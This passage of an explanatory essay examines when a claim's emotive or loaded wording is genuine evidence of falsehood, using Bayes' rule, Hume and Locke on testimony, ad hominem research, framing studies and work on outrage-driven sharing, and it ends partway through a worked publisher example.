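# When a claim's tone is evidence about its truth, and when it is a misleading shortcut

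## What tone is, and how a cue counts as evidence

The tone of a claim is the way it is worded, apart from the facts it asserts. Suppose a city council votes to raise bus fares by 10 per cent. One news site runs the headline "Council raises bus fares by 10 per cent". Another runs "Shameless council slaps shock 10 per cent on your bus fares!" Both report the same rise, so the council's minutes would confirm both or neither. Many readers would still trust the second headline less, and it is not obvious whether they would be reasoning well.

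People have long judged testimony by its manner, and philosophers were writing about the habit by the seventeenth century. Psychologists now test whether liars give themselves away by how they talk, and how readers respond to emotive headlines. Computer scientists train programs to sort true posts from false ones, and those programs can pick up on wording just as people do. Critics object that judging claims by their tone penalises people who are upset or who never learned to write like an official. Both the habit and the objection have some merit, and saying where each applies requires a few definitions and a little probability.

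### Tone, loaded wording and register

Tone covers emotional, loaded, confident, hesitant, formal and neutral wording. Loaded wording is the narrower term. It means words that convey approval, disapproval or alarm along with the facts, as "regime" does where "government" would pick out the same body. "Shameless" and "slaps" do this in the bus headline. (Some loaded words also add a factual assertion of their own, a complication for the next section.)

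A register is the variety of language that a speaker uses in a setting or community, such as formal, tabloid, dialect or clinical. An outsider can mistake a register for a tone. A tabloid editor may use "slaps" for every price rise, whether or not the story is accurate, and a surgeon's notes may describe a catastrophic injury in the same flat phrases as a sprain. The wording is therefore little evidence of whether a particular story is accurate or how badly a particular patient is hurt.

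"Emotional" can describe a text or the person reading it. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish emotional language from the reader's reaction, the reader's mood beforehand and appeals to emotion. To isolate the language, they took false claims that fact-checkers had already examined and wrote a high-emotion and a low-emotion version of each, keeping the core claim the same. In two of their experiments, readers in a worse mood believed the false claims more, while emotional wording made readers believe them less. Treating mood and wording as one variable would have mixed two opposite effects.

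Expressed confidence is different from emotion. "This will definitely cost 4,000 jobs" is confident but unemotional, while "I'm terrified this might cost some jobs" is emotional but hedged. In a 2026 study of Chinese readers, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, vague sourcing and vague numbers were both associated with greater rejection of debunked claims. Neither kind of vagueness expresses emotion, so readers seem to respond to expressed confidence itself. Whether they should depends on how often vague claims turn out to be false.

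### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A cue is any observable feature of a claim that a reader might use to judge it. It is evidence if it appears at different rates in true and false claims. Using a cue to judge a claim takes two numbers. The base rate is the share of claims of that kind that are false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the cue appears in false claims than in true ones. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat this ratio as the natural measure of how informative a piece of evidence is. When the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change a reader's belief, however much of it there is.

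Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, joins the two numbers. It is simplest in odds. A 10 per cent chance that a claim is false means odds of 1 to 9. The rule then reads:

odds of falsehood after seeing the cue = odds of falsehood before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 60 per cent of false claims and 20 per cent of true claims contain loaded wording. (These figures are invented; measured ones come later.) The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. If half of all claims are false, the odds of falsehood start at 1 to 1 and loaded wording moves them to 3 to 1, which raises the probability from 50 to 75 per cent. If one claim in ten is false, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. If one in a hundred is false, odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent.

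Counting claims gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false. If 60 of the false claims and 180 of the 900 true ones are loaded, then 60 of the 240 loaded claims, or a quarter, are false.

Neutral wording is a cue too. On the same figures, it appears in 40 per cent of false claims and 80 per cent of true ones, so it halves the odds that a claim is false.

| Base rate of falsehood | If the wording is loaded | If the wording is neutral |
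|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.5% |

In the top right cell, where half the claims are false, a calm and neutral claim still has a one in three chance of being false. Its tone lowers the risk, but not enough for a reader to assume the claim is true.

How much neutral wording should reassure a reader depends on how common loaded wording is, as well as on the ratio for loaded wording. If loaded words appeared in only 6 per cent of false claims and 2 per cent of true ones, that ratio would still be 3. But neutral wording would then appear in 94 per cent of false claims and 98 per cent of true ones, so a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

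The cue is equally strong in every row of the table, even though the probability moves by 25 points in the first row and by 2 in the last. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an article from an online library of mathematical explanations, uses logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition, so a ratio of 3 adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds wherever the reader starts.

The rows differ in whether that amount is enough. With a ratio of 3, a loaded claim is more likely false than true only if the base rate is above 25 per cent. Below that, loaded wording is still some evidence of falsehood, but the claim is probably true. Whether the evidence is enough also depends on what the reader plans to do. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent might justify a glance at the council's minutes if that takes no effort, but it would not justify calling the reporter a liar.

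### Locke and Hume on the manner of a witness

Locke's chapter "Of Probability", in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), lists what a listener should consider in the testimony of others: the number of witnesses, their integrity, their skill, the author's purpose if the testimony comes from a book, the consistency of the account, and any contrary testimony. Manner of speaking is not on the list, but it comes up in an anecdote. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes froze so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's earlier strange stories because he considered him "a sober fair man", but that this one was certainly a lie.

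The form of the king's reasoning was sensible. The ambassador's sobriety counted in favour of what he said, and it was enough to support tales that were merely odd, but not one that contradicted everything the king had ever seen water do. The king went wrong because he had only seen water in Siam, which was a poor guide to how it behaves in a colder climate. In his next chapter, reprinted in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*, Locke adds the "tempers, designs, oversights" of reporters to the things that make testimony hard to weigh, and concludes that it is "impossible to reduce to precise rules" how far people should assent.

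In *Of Miracles*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, David Hume includes a witness's manner among the reasons to doubt testimony. He says we grow suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, when they are few or of doubtful character, when they have a stake in what they say, and when they testify "with hesitation, or on the contrary, with too violent asseverations". An asseveration is a solemn insistence that one is telling the truth.

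Hume is suspicious of witnesses who hesitate and of witnesses who protest too much, which leaves those who speak in a level tone as the ones to trust. A test of this using frequencies should therefore estimate separate likelihood ratios for hesitant, level and vehement testimony, rather than assume that more confidence is always better or always worse.

Hume writes that our trust in testimony rests only on "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Distrust of vehement witnesses must also be a generalisation from experience, so it could be false, or true of one sort of witness and false of another. Hume offers no count to support it, though he may well have been right about the people he knew.

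Peter Millican, a Hume scholar, reads the passage as a list of factors to balance, which can point in different directions in the same case. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican also credits Hume with implicitly spotting what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, which is focusing on an individual piece of evidence and forgetting how rare the thing is. Millican's example is a medical test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test can be very reliable and most positive results will still be wrong, because almost everyone tested is healthy. The bottom row of the table above works the same way.

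Millican accepts only part of Hume's account. Hume's way of weighing testimony seems to require that each kind of testimony, defined by features such as the witnesses' character and manner, has a typical chance of being true whatever event it reports. Millican rejects this, using the example of a newspaper that prints the result of a daily draw. The paper is equally accurate whatever the result, but some of the four possible results are far more common than others. A report of the most common result is almost certainly true, and a report of the rarest is almost certainly a mistake. So even if calm witnesses are usually right, that does not settle how far to believe a calm witness about a particular event.

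Earman, a philosopher of science, is much harsher. He thinks the essay fails and shows how inadequate Hume's account of induction is without the probability calculus that Bayes and Richard Price were developing at the time. For example, to weigh a hundred experiences against fifty, Hume tells the reader to subtract the smaller number from the larger, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies odds. Hume's remark about violent asseverations still holds despite this criticism, because it assumes only that experience has taught us to notice a speaker's manner.

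### Discounting the speaker and refuting the claim

Hume says that circumstances like these may "diminish or destroy the force" of testimony, not that they prove the opposite. Modern work on argument defines this difference precisely.

Hahn, Harris and Corner include the speaker's reliability in Bayes' rule. In their model, whether someone reports a claim depends on whether the claim is true and whether the speaker is reliable, and the listener is usually unsure of both. To estimate the chance of hearing the report if the claim is true, the listener averages the chances that a reliable speaker and an unreliable one would make it, weighted by how likely the listener thinks each kind of speaker is. The listener does the same for the case where the claim is false, and the ratio of the two results determines how much the report should change the listener's belief.

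Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, calculate how a speaker's reliability affects belief in a claim. They assume that an unreliable speaker is as likely to say one thing as its opposite, whatever the truth. Suppose a listener starts out 50 per cent confident in a claim and gives the speaker a 60 per cent chance of being reliable, and that reliable speakers are never wrong. The listener will hear the speaker assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true (0.6 from the reliable case plus half of 0.4) and 0.2 if it is false. Belief rises to 80 per cent and can go no higher on this speaker's word, however strong the argument. If the chance of reliability is zero, the two probabilities are equal and belief stays at 50 per cent.

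This limits how far tone can lower belief in a claim by discrediting the speaker. If ranting makes a listener doubt that the speaker knows anything, the most it can do in this model is cancel the speaker's testimony, which returns belief to its starting point. Belief falls below that point only when the speaker's saying something makes it less likely to be true, as with a known liar, and ranting alone seldom shows that.

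The two sets of figures can be combined. Suppose the speaker's word raises the listener's belief to 80 per cent, making the odds of falsehood 1 to 4, and that loaded wording appears in 60 per cent of false claims of this sort and 20 per cent of true ones. Loaded wording then triples the odds of falsehood to 3 to 4, which lowers belief to about 57 per cent. Neutral wording would have halved them to 1 to 8, raising belief to about 89 per cent. The loaded wording greatly reduces the speaker's credibility, but the listener still has more reason to believe the claim than before hearing it.

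Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues in which, for instance, someone says that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address containing the words "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced the other person in the dialogue should be. Better evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and the two together raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the multiplication in the model predicts.

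Logic textbooks treat remarks about the speaker as a fallacy, *ad hominem*, or argument against the person. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argue that textbook fallacies are better seen as forms of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. Oaksford and Hahn apply this to *ad hominem* in two cases. In one, a woman urges you to invest in her company, and you then learn that she is a sociopath. If you had no view of the company beforehand and thought she was reliable, your belief in the investment was 99.5 per cent. Cutting her reliability to a half lowers it to 75. In the other, a doctor tells you to give up smoking, and you learn that she smokes. You were already, say, 80 per cent sure that stopping was wise, so the same cut in reliability lowers your belief only from 99.9 to 92 per cent. An attack on the speaker lowers belief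 less when the listener has other grounds for the claim.

They then ran an experiment with 32 students. In the dialogues, one person has heard a man argue, for example, that Ford cars drive better, and a second person objects that the man doesn't know the first thing about cars. Average belief in the claim fell from 0.50 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks that broke a recognised rule of fair discussion moved the ratings about as much as a control remark that broke none. That is a problem for a rival account from van Eemeren and colleagues, whose own participants had rated personal attacks as unreasonable. Both results may be right, since a listener can think a remark is out of order and still learn something from it. With 32 students and a handful of topics, the finding is suggestive at best. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, got a similar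 result and doubt that jurors can ignore a witness's bad character when a judge directs them to.

Tone, like a remark about character, bears on how far to rely on the speaker, and it matters most when the speaker's word is the only evidence. The tone fallacy is the mistake of answering a claim's tone instead of the claim. Suppose a passenger shouts at a council meeting that the number 14 bus has stopped running on Sundays, and a councillor replies that he will not listen to hysterics. His reply gives no reason to think the bus still runs on Sundays. At most, he has pointed to a cue with a modest likelihood ratio, but he treats it as conclusive.

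By objecting to the tone, the councillor has also done something that no ratio captures. *Tone policing and the assertion of authority* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, calls this kind of move "a redirection and a refusal, not simply an intervention". It argues that the person who objects to the tone claims several kinds of authority over the other speaker, including sole authority to set the rules of the conversation. Van Eemeren and colleagues would say that the councillor has broken the freedom rule, under which the parties to a discussion must not stop each other from putting forward a view. Hahn and colleagues regard such rules as a complement to Bayes' rule. They argue that silencing people is not only rude but also bad for finding the truth, because the strongest argument may then go unheard.

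So someone can lower their confidence by exactly the right amount and still owe the passenger an answer, or be courteous to her while privately believing her far less than the evidence warrants.

How much weight a reader should give to tone depends on three questions. Is this kind of wording more common in false claims than in true ones? Does the cue, even if accurate, add anything to what the reader already knows about the source and the evidence? Do frequencies counted in one group of claims also apply to the claim being judged? The worked example, with its figures of 60 and 20 per cent, assumed that the answer to all three was yes.

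## When loaded words change the claim itself

Loaded words often change the claim itself, and a reader can hold a claim's tone against it only if the neutral version makes the same claim. If soldiers panicked and shot two protesters dead, "troops killed protesters" is true but "troops slaughtered protesters" is false, because slaughter means deliberately killing many people.

"Troops slaughtered protesters" cannot be more probable than "troops killed protesters", because slaughter here means killing many people on purpose. Say a reader who has seen some shaky footage is 80 per cent sure that troops killed protesters, and thinks that if they did, there is a 30 per cent chance that they killed many people on purpose. The probability of a slaughter is then 24 per cent. The reader believes the first claim is unlikely and the second likely without holding any opinion about emotive language. The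 neutral sentence "Soldiers deliberately killed a large number of protesters" would also get 24 per cent.

The reader should still be 80 per cent sure that the killing happened, though. If the word "slaughtered" makes the reader less sure that anyone died, the reader is treating it as a sign of a bad source, much as the councillor treated the passenger's shouting. The word might even justify more confidence in the killing, since a witness who reports a slaughter also vouches for the deaths.

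Denying a claim that contains a loaded word is ambiguous, because the denial may reject the whole event or only what the word adds. A fact-checker who marks "troops slaughtered protesters" as false may mean that nobody died, or that two people did. If a database of false claims contains many that exaggerate real events with a loaded word, loaded wording will have a high likelihood ratio for falsehood, but part of that ratio will reflect the false details the words add and not their tone.

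### Colouring, expressives and thick terms

Some loaded words add no fact. The German logician Gottlob Frege compared "This dog howled the whole night" with "This cur howled the whole night" and held that they express the same thought. He called the difference colouring. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, collects Frege's scattered remarks on the subject, including the idea that part of a sentence can fall outside what the speaker asserts. For example, someone who says that the bus was regrettably late has asserted only that it was late, so a listener who isn't sorry cannot call the statement false for that reason.

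Michael Dummett, who called colouring "tone", took Frege to mean that it consists of private mental images, which no two people could know they shared. Sander thinks Dummett misread Frege and that common usage determines what "cur" conveys. If colouring were private, it would give a listener no reliable evidence about the speaker.

Separating words that only add tone from words that change the claim is harder than the example of "dog" and "cur" suggests. Frege thought a poet could swap "walk", "stroll" and "saunter" without altering the thought. Yet a woman who marched to the station walked there but did not stroll, so replacing "walked" with "strolled" would make a true claim false. Even "dog" and "cur" are not always interchangeable in reports of belief. Frege held that words with the same sense can replace each other in such reports without affecting their truth, but Sander notes that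 someone can believe that dogs are adorable without believing that curs are.

"Damn" and "bastard" come closer to pure colouring. In *The expressive dimension*, Potts calls such words expressives and gives them a dimension of meaning separate from what the sentence describes. One reason, which Sauerland discusses in *Beyond Unpluggability* (2007), is that the attitude tends to stay with the speaker however deeply the word is embedded in the sentence. "If that damn bus is late again, I'll walk" does not commit the speaker to the bus being late, but it does reveal annoyance. There are exceptions. In "My father shouted that he wouldn't have that bastard in the house", the contempt is probably the father's. "The damn bus is late" is true whenever "The bus is late" is true, so a listener who doubts the first sentence more is reacting to the speaker.

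Potts's system assumes that no single word both describes something and expresses an attitude toward it. Sander objects that the system therefore can't account for "cur", which names a dog and also insults it. Much of the loaded vocabulary in the news, including "regime", also describes and expresses an attitude at once.

Some moral words both describe and evaluate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985 for ideas such as treachery, brutality and courage, which evaluate people but plausibly apply only when the facts support them. Nobody can truthfully call a guard brutal just for arriving late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* says that applying such a word "somehow" involves both evaluation and description, but philosophers disagree about how. Väyrynen's *Thick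 Concepts and Underdetermination* describes the standard view, that the evaluation is part of the meaning of a word like "rude". The alternative is that speakers only convey the evaluation by using the word.

The dispute affects whether a doubter is rejecting the claim or only its wording. A man might agree that the guards beat the prisoners but think the prisoners deserved it. If the evaluation is part of what "brutal" means, he has to say that "the guards were brutal" is false. If speakers merely convey the evaluation by using the word, he should admit that the sentence is true and object to the choice of word.

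Linguists can test cases like this by stating the claim, explicitly taking back the disputed part, and checking whether the result sounds contradictory. Pascale Willemsen describes this cancellability test in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, and she and Kevin Reuter have applied it to thick terms. It works on loaded words in general. "Troops slaughtered the protesters, but only two of them, and by accident" sounds contradictory, which suggests that scale and intent are part of the claim's content. "That damn bus is late, though I'm not annoyed about it" sounds odd, but the bus could still be late.

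Speakers can also redefine a loaded word to suit their case. A campaigner who says that real public transport is free public transport can then call a council's 10 per cent fare rise an attack on public transport itself. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a persuasive definition, in which the word keeps its emotional force while the speaker changes what it applies to. He considered that force subjective, a matter of the word's effect on people's behaviour. Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, think that these definitions persuade through implicit arguments that listeners may not notice. Here the argument might be that public transport is worth defending, that charging for it destroys it, and that the council therefore deserves opposition.

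If there is an argument, a listener can ask which step is wrong. Macagno and Walton distinguish conflicts of values from conflicts of classification. Two people who both think theft is wrong may disagree about whether unpaid overtime is theft, which is a conflict of classification. If they agree on what to call it but disagree about how bad it is, that is a conflict of values. *When Meaning Becomes Controversial* (Pruś and Macagno, 2024) offers eight critical questions for judging contested definitions and tries them out on arguments over racism, war, peace and feminism. A reader who rejects "the council has abolished public transport" probably rejects the campaigner's definition but accepts the reported fare.

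### What the choice of words gives away

Some pairs of descriptions state the same fact, and neither is insulting. If 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a treatment, 15 per cent die within five years, so the two statements are logically equivalent. People still rate the treatment more highly when they hear the survival figure, and psychologists long regarded this as irrational. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that it is irrational only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Speakers seldom choose at random, so their choices leak information.

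In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie report an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white, and others had one with five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice. When black came up three times, 83 per cent of the people with one black side described the outcome in terms of black, against 36 per cent of those with five. People tend to mention the colour that has come up more often than they expected.

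A listener who never sees the die can use this to infer which one was rolled. The likelihood ratio is 83 to 36, or about 2.3, so someone who thinks the two dice equally likely and then hears "black three times out of six" should be about 70 per cent sure that the die has one black side. If they hear "white three times out of six" instead, they should be about 21 per cent sure, even though both reports describe the same rolls.

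Speakers also reveal their attitudes by how they describe the same facts. In one study, people acting as supervisors gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie later told people about either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with the same record, and asked them to describe that record to a supervisor. People were much more likely to give the success rate if the team was brilliant. The supervisors in the earlier study therefore had some reason to read a success rate as a recommendation.

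This doesn't prove that listeners are making inferences, since they may simply like words such as "success". *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) gives evidence that inference alone can produce the effect. One group of participants read a description worded one way or the other and guessed the normal level. A second group saw only those guesses and a full description that favoured neither wording, and their ratings still showed the usual gap.

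Grammar can also imply a claim that the words don't state. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" and "Boys are just as good as girls at math" are logically equivalent, but whichever group comes last seems to set the standard. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 American adults read a short news report containing one of these sentences, then asked them which sex was naturally more skilled at maths. Among those who did not say the comparison had influenced their answer, 77 per cent chose boys after "girls are as good as boys" and 35 per cent after the reverse. The gap was narrower, 51 against 29 per cent, among those who did, perhaps because some of them had noticed the implication and rejected it. The question did not offer "neither" as an answer, which will have inflated the raw percentages, but the pattern held when answers were weighted by confidence.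 Participants who sided with the implied standard also did better on a separate test of drawing this kind of inference, getting 80 per cent of answers right against 70.

People can be swayed by a claim's wording even when they know it was chosen at random. Leong asked 439 students to rate a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording, and others that a computer had picked it at random. A random choice gives no information about the player beyond the statistic itself, yet the wording made a similar difference in both groups. This is a problem for the leakage account, in which people infer information from a speaker's choice of words, because a simple liking for positive words would predict the same result. Leong suggests that people make this inference quickly and mostly unconsciously, and that knowing the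 wording is random doesn't affect it.

The results were different in a game where a speaker could see how full two cups were but could describe only one of them, as full or empty, and a listener had to guess whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the hidden one. When both players scored for a correct guess, speakers said "full" in 76 per cent of rounds where the described cup was fuller and 27 per cent where it was emptier, and listeners followed the hint. When speakers scored only if the listener guessed wrong, their choice of word no longer depended on which cup was fuller, and listeners stopped following it. A follow-up weakens this result, because pairs were just as likely to settle on the opposite code when Leong reversed the wording of the question. The result still suggests that people stop trusting a speaker's choice of words when they have learned from experience that the speaker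 gains by misleading them.

Researchers disagree about how widely a speaker's choice of words leaks information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, do not think anyone has established such leakage in choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. They do report that participants often see nothing wrong with responding to wording. Just over half thought a patient would do well to be influenced by whether the doctor spoke of the 80 per cent cured or the 20 per cent still sick. In all these studies, the wording leaks the speaker's expectation or opinion. A hostile word bears on whether the claim is true only if hostile speakers get their facts wrong more often.

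### A test in three steps

A reader who feels less inclined to believe a loaded claim can find out why as follows.

1. Write out the factual core that the loaded version shares with its neutral twin.
2. List what the loaded version adds, and estimate how likely each addition is if the core is true.
3. Ask what the speaker's choice of that word reveals, given how this speaker usually talks.

Suppose a coroner writes that a woman killed her neighbour, and a prosecutor charges that she murdered him. Both claim that she killed him, but on a definition that Macagno uses as an example, "murder" adds that the killing was unlawful and, typically, that she planned it with malice. A reader who is 95 per cent sure of the killing, and who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it was murder if it happened, should be 57 per cent sure of the murder. The 38-point drop comes entirely from the added content,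 because the law supplies the name of the charge and the word is therefore no evidence of the prosecutor's temper.

Suppose a neighbour says, "Those clowns on the council have put the fares up by 10 per cent." The core is the fare rise. The council's minutes could neither confirm nor refute what "clowns" adds, so any extra doubt has to come from the third step. That doubt may be justified if the neighbour's contempt makes him quick to repeat unflattering rumours about the council. If he calls every public body a bunch of clowns, his listeners learn nothing new from the word and should believe him as much as if he had said "the council".

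In a third case, an inquiry establishes that soldiers blocked the exits of a square and fired into an unarmed crowd until 300 people were dead. One newspaper reports that troops slaughtered protesters, and another that troops killed protesters. The inquiry has confirmed everything that "slaughtered" adds, so the second step leaves nothing to doubt. "Killed" is true but understates what happened, since it would also describe two deaths in a panic. The third step applies to calm wording too. Readers who trust the second newspaper may assume it would have used a stronger word for a massacre, and so form a false idea of the event from a true sentence.

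### Changing the tone and keeping the claim

To measure how tone affects belief, an experimenter has to vary the tone and hold the claim fixed, as Phillips and colleagues set out to do. If the emotional version also asserts more than the neutral one, readers may believe it less because of the added content, not the tone. That would be reasonable, since the neutral version might be 80 per cent likely to be true and the emotional one only 24 per cent. But the added content cannot be a good reason to believe the emotional version more.

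An experimenter can reduce the problem by showing either version and then asking only about the core claim, "Did troops kill any protesters?", since the added content gives readers no reason to think a killing less likely. Using only words like "damn" would also help, but it would produce headlines that no newspaper would print. Or a separate group of readers could list what each version asserts, so that the experimenter can discard the pairs that don't match.

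Even when the two versions of a claim are perfectly matched, a paired experiment measures the effect of the words together with whatever readers infer about the person who would write them. Sher and McKenzie point out that participants in an experiment learn a fact only as somebody's statement of it, in particular words. Assigning the versions at random makes the wording uninformative, but participants usually don't know this has been done, and Leong's students took no notice when they were told. Readers who trust the loaded version less may be prejudiced against strong feeling, or they may have correctly noticed that the people who usually write that way are careless with facts, and the difference in ratings looks the same in both cases.

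## Why tone might track truth, and when it adds nothing new

A reader who distrusts loaded prose because careless people write it is guessing at why tone and truth are linked. There are other causes, and some make emotional wording a sign that a claim is true. Another affects which claims a reader sees, rather than who writes in which tone.

### Distress, salesmanship and carelessness

Terrible events upset the people who see them, so strong wording should be more common in true reports of such events than in false ones. A woman who has just seen a bus hit a cyclist will probably sound upset when she phones the local radio station, and a listener might wonder about her if she sounded detached. The pattern holds only for claims that would upset the speaker if they were true, and it weakens if people who invent accidents can imitate a shaken witness.

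False claims make people angry too, including those who correct them. In *Angry but Accurate*, Choi and Ferrara (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort 264,737 posts about COVID-19 into those supporting a false claim and those opposing one. The opposing posts were angrier and more negative. The differences were modest, and the classifier will have misfiled some posts, but a reader who took anger as a sign of falsehood would have been slightly misled.

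In *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, Chuai, Sergeeva and Lenzini (2025) found that corrections from other users provoke outrage in the replies to misleading posts. Outraged replies may then be good evidence that the post is false, even though the people writing them are right about the facts.

Someone who wants to sell a cure or stir up a crowd has a reason to exaggerate, so false claims should contain more loaded wording. The emotion in that wording varies by topic. Hosseini and Staab (2023), in *Emotional Framing in the Spreading of False and True Claims*, scored the emotional words in four collections of claims with known verdicts: 752 about the Syrian war, 1,366 about health, 1,892 about COVID-19 and 884 about politics. False claims about the war were more fearful than true ones. False health claims were happier, which Hosseini and Staab attribute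 to companies promising outstanding cures for cancer and diabetes. False political claims were angrier, but true ones were slightly more fearful. A reader who learned from the war claims to distrust fear would misjudge political claims and miss the false promises of cures.

The health result is less solid than it looks. The verdicts came from a website whose reviewers scored each story from 0 to 5 and took off points for overclaiming, among other things. Hosseini and Staab counted any story below 3 as false. A story could therefore lose points for being too cheerful, so some of the correlation between tone and verdict was built into the labels.

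Carelessness is a third possible cause. Checking facts and choosing sober words both take time, so a publisher that rushes one may rush the other. Michael Brown, an astronomer at Monash University in Australia, applies this reasoning to scientific papers. Meticulous research takes months or years, so he expects the people who do it to proofread the manuscript. His example is a preprint by Ermanno Borra and Eric Trottier, who thought they had probably detected signals from extraterrestrials. Blurry graphs and captions on the wrong page made Brown wary. He then found that the results relied on Fourier analysis, a mathematical method that can pick up artefacts. Haste could have caused both the blurry graphs and the risky choice of method. This one case is weak evidence, though, because Brown would have had little reason to write about a scruffy paper that turned out to be sound.

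### What people pass on

Most readers see only the claims that others have chosen to pass on, and those choices aren't random.

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate". Each additional such word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. Purely moral words and purely emotional words had smaller and less consistent effects. For gun control and climate change, the boost was larger among people who shared the tweeter's politics than among opponents. Negative moral-emotional words reduced retweets about same-sex marriage, at a time when most people tweeting about it were celebrating.

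Brady and colleagues didn't measure whether the tweets were true. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) came closer by comparing links to trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. It reports eight observational studies, covering 1,063,298 Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, and two experiments with 1,475 people. On Twitter, the odds that replies contained outrage were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high for links to untrustworthy sources as for links to trustworthy ones. On Facebook, links that drew more "angry" reactions also got more shares, whether or not the source was trustworthy.

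In the observational studies, "misinformation" means a link to a publisher that professional raters consider poor, even if the story itself is true. "Outrage" in those studies means the audience's reaction, and a calmly worded report of a scandal can also provoke it. The experiments avoided the labelling problem by using headlines that fact-checkers had rated one by one. People said they were more willing to share headlines that provoked more outrage, whether the headlines were accurate or false.

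On Facebook, angry reactions also went with more sharing of unopened links, but so did other emotional reactions. Someone who shares an unopened link can go only by the headline and source, not by the facts in the rest of the article. In Northwestern University's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (2024), Brady blames the combination of human psychology and algorithms for feeds that contain too much outrageous content. McLoughlin and colleagues point out that an algorithm may promote an article because readers are furious that it is false.

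### How selection changes a correlation

Selection can leave a correlation unchanged, weaken it, hide it or create one. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 60 of the 100 false ones and 180 of the 900 true ones are loaded. Suppose people share every loaded claim twice as often as a neutral one, whether or not it is true. A reader's feed then holds 120 false and 360 true loaded claims where it would have held 60 and 180. A quarter of the loaded claims are still false, so a reader who gives each one a 25 per cent chance of being false is still right.

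Two other figures do change. The feed as a whole is now 13 per cent false instead of 10, because it contains more loaded claims and those are more often false. Loaded wording now appears in 75 per cent of the false claims and 33 per cent of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.25 instead of 3. A researcher counting at the publishers and another counting in the feed would report different ratios, and both would be correct. But a reader who applies the publishers' ratio of 3 to the feed's 13 per cent gets a 31 per cent chance that a loaded claim is false, which is too high.

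Selecting claims by both their wording and something else that bears on truth creates a correlation between the two. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with two dice. Learning that the first die shows 6 doesn't help you predict the second unless you also know that the total is 7, in which case the second must show 1.

The same thing can happen with claims. Suppose half of 1,000 claims are startling and half are mundane, and writers use loaded wording for half of each. Startling claims are false 40 per cent of the time and mundane ones 10 per cent, however they are worded, so loaded and neutral claims are equally likely to be false, at 25 per cent. People pass on a claim if it is startling or loaded, and ignore the 250 that are neither. Among the claims they pass on, 125 of the 500 loaded ones are false, which is still 25 per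 cent, but 100 of the 250 neutral ones are false, which is 40 per cent. Neutral claims are now more likely to be false than loaded ones, because people pass on a neutral claim only if it is startling.

The same filter can also hide a real warning sign. If loaded wording raised the false share to 60 per cent among startling claims and 20 per cent among mundane ones, 40 per cent of loaded claims would be false across all 1,000, against 25 per cent of neutral claims. In the feed, 40 per cent of both kinds would be false. A reader who sees only the feed should use the feed's figures, but would be wrong to apply them elsewhere, because a correlation that selection has created or removed rarely holds in other settings.

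Hosseini and Staab's figures allow a rough check on real posts. In their political collection, 60 per cent of the mainly angry claims and 46 per cent of the mainly happy ones were false. When each group is weighted by its average number of retweets, those figures become 65 and 29 per cent. The gap widens from 14 points to about 35, chiefly because happy claims got far more retweets when they were true. A few hugely popular posts can dominate averages like these. The direction isn't stable either. Among some 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, false rumours reached more people when the replies to them were more positive, while true rumours spread further when the replies were more negative.

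### A careful publisher and a careless one

Even when loaded claims are false more often, a reader may learn nothing from the wording. Suppose a careful publisher and a careless one each issue 100 claims. The careful publisher gets 10 per cent of its claims wrong and words 10 per cent in loaded language. The careless one gets 50 per cent wrong and words 70 per cent in loaded language. Neither is more likely to use loaded language when it is wrong than when it is right.

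| Claims | False | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful publisher, loaded | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Careful publisher, neutral | 9 | 81 | 10% |
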